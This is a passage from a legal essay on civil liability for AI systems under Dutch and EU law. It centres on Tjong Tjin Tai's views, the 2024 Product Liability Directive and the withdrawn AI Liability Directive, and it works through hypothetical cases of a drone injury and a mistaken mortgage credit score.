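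The best argument for holding the possessor or keeper liable is that the passer-by can see whose drone hit her, or at least has a better chance of finding out than of proving a flaw in its software. The courier company also decides where and when the drone flies, earns money from the flights and is responsible for maintenance. Maintenance matters because, as Engelhard warns, the defects that arise after the sale through collisions, repairs, network errors and neglected upkeep should not be underestimated. Professional drone operators already had to carry liability insurance in 2018, so there would usually be money to compensate the victim.

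The argument is weaker for hobby drones. Custers notes that private users had no duty to insure, and that their drones did not need the plate with contact details that professional drones carried. The pilot may also be out of sight, and strict liability does not help a victim who cannot find the possessor.

Engelhard doubts that liability will move to manufacturers, although she would hold them liable for technological risks that a user could not foresee. Manufacturers have several defences and little reason to settle while the law is uncertain, so victims of self-driving cars will probably turn to the car's keeper or owner under the traffic rules. She predicts this from the legal rules, without figures on actual claims. If she is right, this is a problem for Wagner, because liability gives a manufacturer a reason to improve its software only if victims can win their cases, and Wagner himself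 thinks proving a defect is much like proving negligence.

For the drone, a keeper rule with a right of recourse seems the better solution. The courier company's insurer would compensate the passer-by and could then pursue the manufacturer. It would have the expertise to do so and, after enough similar accidents, the data. Wagner is right that this second claim costs money, but otherwise the passer-by, who has a broken collarbone, would have to argue about the landing software herself.

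## Proposals, later citations and changes in European law, 2018–2026

In 2016 Tjong Tjin Tai thought Dutch product liability could not cover software unless the statute was changed. Apart from that, he was fairly content with the Civil Code in 2017. Tilburg University's record of *Liability for (semi-)autonomous systems* mentions no proposals, and the clearest public account of what he would change dates from 2024.

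In between he published *Liability for AI-decisionmaking*, a chapter in *The Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*. Its title refers to decisions rather than robots, and a decision can harm people without physical contact, for example by denying them a loan. The handbook came out in August 2022, a month before the European Commission proposed two directives on liability and AI, so the chapter could not discuss their final wording.

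In the second edition of the *Research Handbook in Data Science and Law* (2024), Tjong Tjin Tai's chapter "Liability for artificial intelligence" replaces the 2018 one, and a new chapter by Tycho de Graaf covers EU law. *Conclusions on data science and law* (Mak, Tjong Tjin Tai and Berlee, 2024) summarises Tjong Tjin Tai's position in one paragraph. Since he is one of the three editors, the summary is probably accurate, but it gives few of his reasons.

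According to this summary, negligence and its civil-law equivalent provide a basis for AI liability, but its value is limited. Whether that is enough is a question of policy. Tjong Tjin Tai prefers rules for each sector to one regime for all AI, and suggests that rules might need to differ between commercial and private activity, and between finished products and intermediate parts. He also names three possible changes to the law: strict liability for certain kinds of AI, product liability for algorithms, and some compensation for pure economic loss.

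This sounds less optimistic than his 2017 conclusion, but that was about Dutch law, which already allows claims for pure economic loss. The main difference seems to be his view of strict liability. In the lecture he looked for it in the existing articles on children, animals and things, but by 2024 he thought legislators might have to introduce it for some kinds of AI.

### A wrong credit score

Suppose a teacher applies for a mortgage of €250,000. The bank's scoring program, supplied by a software firm, treats a student loan he repaid years ago as unpaid, so the bank turns him down. Another lender accepts him but charges half a percentage point more, which costs him about €1,250 in the first year. Because he suffers no injury or property damage, this is a pure economic loss.

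To win in negligence, the teacher must show that somebody was careless. But the bank may have tested the program on thousands of old applications, and the software firm may have relied on records from a credit agency. In *Tort Liability and Artificial Intelligence*, De Bruyne and Ooms (2025) quote the French lawyer Jean-Sébastien Borghetti's point about product liability that when a diagnostic tool gives a wrong diagnosis, there is no obvious malfunction from which a court could presume a defect. A wrong credit score raises the same problem because it looks just like a correct one.

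The mistake may also be in the data. Mak and colleagues quote a passage from the 2024 chapter in which Tjong Tjin Tai writes that the quality and content of the data determine how AI operates. The teacher may therefore have to find out whether the credit agency recorded the loan wrongly or the program misread a correct record. Tjong Tjin Tai listed precautions in 2017, such as testing and thinking through scenarios, but they help the teacher only if he can find out which one somebody neglected.

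### Product liability for algorithms

The EU has changed product liability for algorithms. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 directive for products that come onto the market or into service after 9 December 2026. The old rules continue to apply to earlier products, so courts will use both sets for years.

The new definition of a product includes software, whether it is part of a machine or supplied separately, which settles a question the 1985 directive left open. Like the Dutch Civil Code, Belgium's product liability act was worded narrowly, and De Bruyne and Ooms note that it covered only tangible goods. Dutch legislators have until the same date in December 2026 to make the change to the Civil Code that Tjong Tjin Tai thought necessary in 2016. The passer-by injured by the drone could then sue the developer of a separately supplied landing program without proving that the developer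 was careless.

The directive partly follows his distinction between commercial and private activity. It does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. A student who shares a scoring program online for free therefore cannot face a product liability claim, but a firm that sells one can. Supplying software in return for personal data usually counts as commercial activity too.

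The directive instead makes both the maker of a defective component and the manufacturer of the finished product liable, largely under the same rules, although the component maker has an extra defence if the fault lay in the design of the finished product. A milder regime for parts would protect small software firms. But if the passer-by could sue only the maker of the part that failed, she would have to work out whether the camera or the landing program had caused the accident. Under the directive, she can claim from the drone's manufacturer in either case.

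The directive also requires courts to consider the effect of a product's ability to learn after release when they decide whether it is defective. A manufacturer can no longer rely on the defence that a defect arose after the sale if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update that was within its control. The development-risk defence remains available, although member states may restrict it for particular kinds of product.

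The rules on evidence may matter just as much in practice. If the victim presents enough facts to make a claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules, or if it obviously malfunctioned. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the manufacturer can then try to disprove it. Tjong Tjin Tai had suggested presumptions of proof in 2017, but for the duty of care rather than for strict liability.

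De Bruyne and Ooms doubt that these disclosure rules will work the same way everywhere, because national judges must interpret words such as "relevant" and "proportionate". A Dutch court might order a firm to hand over its training data where a Belgian court would accept a summary of its tests. The concern is fair, but victims in both countries would still be better off than under the 1985 directive, which had no disclosure rule.

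None of this helps the teacher, because although the scoring program is now a product, the directive covers only death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property that the owner uses only for professional purposes and data that anyone uses for such purposes, which rules out the argument that the program corrupted his file at the bank. Its preamble lists pure economic loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination among the harms that do not by themselves lead to liability.

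If the refusal had caused the teacher a medically recognised depression, his harm would qualify as damage, because personal injury includes such psychological harm. But he would still have to show that the program was defective, and it is far from obvious what safety means for a program that assesses mortgage applications.

### Pure economic loss

Pure economic loss is therefore the most important gap for algorithms that only make decisions. According to Mak and colleagues, Tjong Tjin Tai thinks that the law should not exclude such loss completely, but that some restrictions may be defensible.

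The teacher can claim the extra interest under article 6:162 of the Dutch Civil Code if he proves fault. He would have more trouble in Germany, where the main fault provision protects listed interests such as life, health and property, and usually does not cover purely financial loss. Two applicants misjudged by the same program could therefore get different results in the two countries.

The case for some restriction is that a faulty scoring program may misjudge 100,000 applicants before anyone notices, and each of them could have a claim. Other people also lose money when the teacher's mortgage falls through, including the seller of the house and the estate agent, who gets no commission. A reasonable limit would be to compensate the people the program assessed, since the developer knew their finances depended on it, but not the seller or the estate agent.

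Data protection law already fills part of the gap. The General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to keep personal data accurate, and article 82 provides compensation for financial and other damage caused by a breach of the regulation. In a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the European Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. Such decisions are subject to special restrictions. The teacher has a reasonable claim because somebody processed a false statement about his loan.

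His claim would be weaker if the program had used correct facts about him but given too much weight to his postcode, because he would then have to find another breach of the regulation. The regulation protects only human beings. If the same program wrongly rejects a small company that wants to buy a new oven, and the company loses a profitable contract as a result, it cannot use article 82. The new product liability rules do not cover the lost profit either. The company would have to prove fault, and it could recover the profit only in a country whose law compensates that kind of loss.

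### Strict liability and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

No EU legislation imposes strict liability on all users of AI, or even on all users of dangerous AI. The Commission came closest to common rules for users with the AI Liability Directive, which it proposed in September 2022 together with the new product liability rules. The proposal kept the fault requirement and was meant to make it easier for victims to prove their case.

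The proposed directive relied partly on the AI Act, the EU's safety law for AI, which entered into force in August 2024 and classes AI systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. Under the directive, a court could have ordered the software firm or the bank to disclose evidence about a high-risk system that the teacher suspected had harmed him. The court would have presumed that the firm's failure to check its data caused his score if he proved the failure and it was reasonably likely to have influenced the score. He would still have had to show that the score led to the refusal. The firm could have rebutted the presumption, or avoided it by showing that he had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link himself.

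This would have helped with one difficult step, establishing the link between a person's carelessness and the program's output. It would not have required German courts to compensate pure economic loss, because national law would still have determined which kinds of damage were covered.

De Bruyne and Ooms objected on more technical grounds that the proposal seemed to equate fault with the breach of a duty of care, whereas Belgian courts use the standard of care to judge conduct and do not require a separate duty. Belgian law also traditionally required that the person had acted freely and could understand the consequences, and the proposal did not make clear whether national courts could keep that requirement. The code that replaced Belgium's old rules in January 2025 no longer mentions this subjective element in its definition of fault, although some Belgian scholars think it survives in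 another form.

Noto La Diega and Bezerra (2024), in *Can there be responsible AI without AI liability?*, thought the proposal did far too little. They considered its focus on fault inadequate because AI systems are becoming more autonomous and unpredictable. They also found its presumptions insufficient for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The Commission had published the proposal two months before ChatGPT appeared. They argued that the AI Act, which requires firms to assess risks in advance, cannot replace compensation for harm that happens anyway, and they favoured harmonising the law towards strict liability.

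They are less persuasive when they call the proposal's reliance on levels of risk misplaced because tort law applies after the risk has led to harm. Legislators have long used risk to decide who should be strictly liable, as in the rules on motor vehicles, and Noto La Diega and Bezerra themselves use the inherent risks of AI to justify strict liability. Risk levels are a reasonable way to decide which cases call for strict liability, even if they are a poor guide to what a particular victim should receive.

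In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. When a bank or another user of AI has to pay compensation therefore still depends on national law, apart from special rules such as those on data protection. Once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, breaching them may help to prove fault under national law, but the teacher will not be able to rely on the disclosure order or the presumption in the proposal.

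Tjong Tjin Tai's suggestion of strict liability for only certain kinds of AI seems better than strict liability for everything. A drone that lands on a pedestrian has clearly gone wrong, but a credit score is usually an estimate of probability, and an applicant with a low score who later repays every instalment has not shown that the score was wrong. If banks had to pay for every estimate that turned out too pessimistic, they would have a reason to stop estimating or to lend to almost nobody. Strict liability would work for the teacher's false loan record, because a court can check whether he repaid the loan, but much less well for a dispute about how much weight his postcode deserved.

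### One scheme or separate rules

Two EU bodies had proposed broader schemes before the Commission did. The Expert Group on Liability for New Technologies, which the Commission had set up, reported in November 2019. It concluded that national law gave victims at least basic protection, but that the complexity and opacity of AI could leave some without the compensation they deserved. It recommended strict liability for producers, and for operators of technology that may typically cause significant harm in public spaces, along with a set of duties of care. It saw no need to give robots legal personality.

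Two of the group's other recommendations would help the teacher. The group wanted technology to record what it does, where this is appropriate and proportionate, and missing records would count against the party responsible. It also thought that an operator who uses an autonomous system in place of a human assistant should be as liable for the system as for the assistant. If a bank has to pay when a loan officer carelessly misreads a file, it should also pay when its program makes the same mistake. This resembles Tjong Tjin Tai's idea of asking whether the act would have been wrongful if a person had done it, but the group based liability on the bank's responsibility for others, not on the bank's own duty of care.

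The European Parliament went further in its resolution of 20 October 2020, which contained a complete draft regulation. As De Bruyne and Ooms describe it, operators of high-risk systems would be strictly liable, while operators of other systems would be liable unless they proved that they were not at fault. They could do this by showing that they had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed the available updates. The draft also covered some immaterial harm that led to a verifiable economic loss, which is more than the new product liability directive does.

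The teacher's case would depend on whether credit scoring was on the high-risk list. If it was, the bank could not defend itself by showing that it had been careful. Otherwise, a bank with decent records would probably avoid liability by showing that it had monitored the program and kept it up to date. A general scheme therefore still needs a list of dangerous uses, and legislators would repeat much of the argument about sectors when deciding what to put on it.

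A general scheme spares victims from waiting for legislators to reach their sector. A bank, an insurer and a landlord might all use the same scoring program, and it would be odd if a borrower received compensation for a false record while a tenant did not. Firms that sell to all three would also have only one set of rules to follow.

Separate rules make it easier to match liability to the harm. Road traffic already has compulsory insurance and long experience with injury claims, so strict liability for self-driving cars is easy to add. Lending has supervisors and data protection rules, and the losses are usually financial. A rule that suits a car crash may be too harsh for a loan refusal, or fail to cover the loss, as the product liability directive does.

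Mak and colleagues say the EU's safety and liability proposals, which de Graaf discusses in his chapter, follow a sector-specific approach. This is surprising because, although the AI Act lists high-risk uses by area, the product liability directive applies to nearly all products and the proposed AI Liability Directive was not confined to any sector. Only the AI Act resembles what Tjong Tjin Tai recommends, and it contains safety duties, not rules on who must pay damages.

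General and sector-specific rules are easier to combine than participants in the debate suggest. People use large language models for everything from medical advice to job applications, so a general rule makes sense for their developers. When a bank uses such a model to assess mortgage applications, rules for lenders could determine what it owes to rejected applicants. The EU now has a general rule for producers, although it does not cover pure economic loss. The EU has left most of the rules on users' liability to the member states.

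### Later citations

There is little sign that the 2018 chapter shaped this debate. De Bruyne and Ooms do not cite it, although their 102 footnotes cover much of the European literature on AI and liability. They do cite a chapter on legal personhood from the same Cambridge handbook as Tjong Tjin Tai's 2022 contribution. A single work is weak evidence of how widely others have used the 2018 chapter. The fullest public discussion of his views on AI liability since 2018 is the editors' summary of the successor he co-wrote to that chapter.
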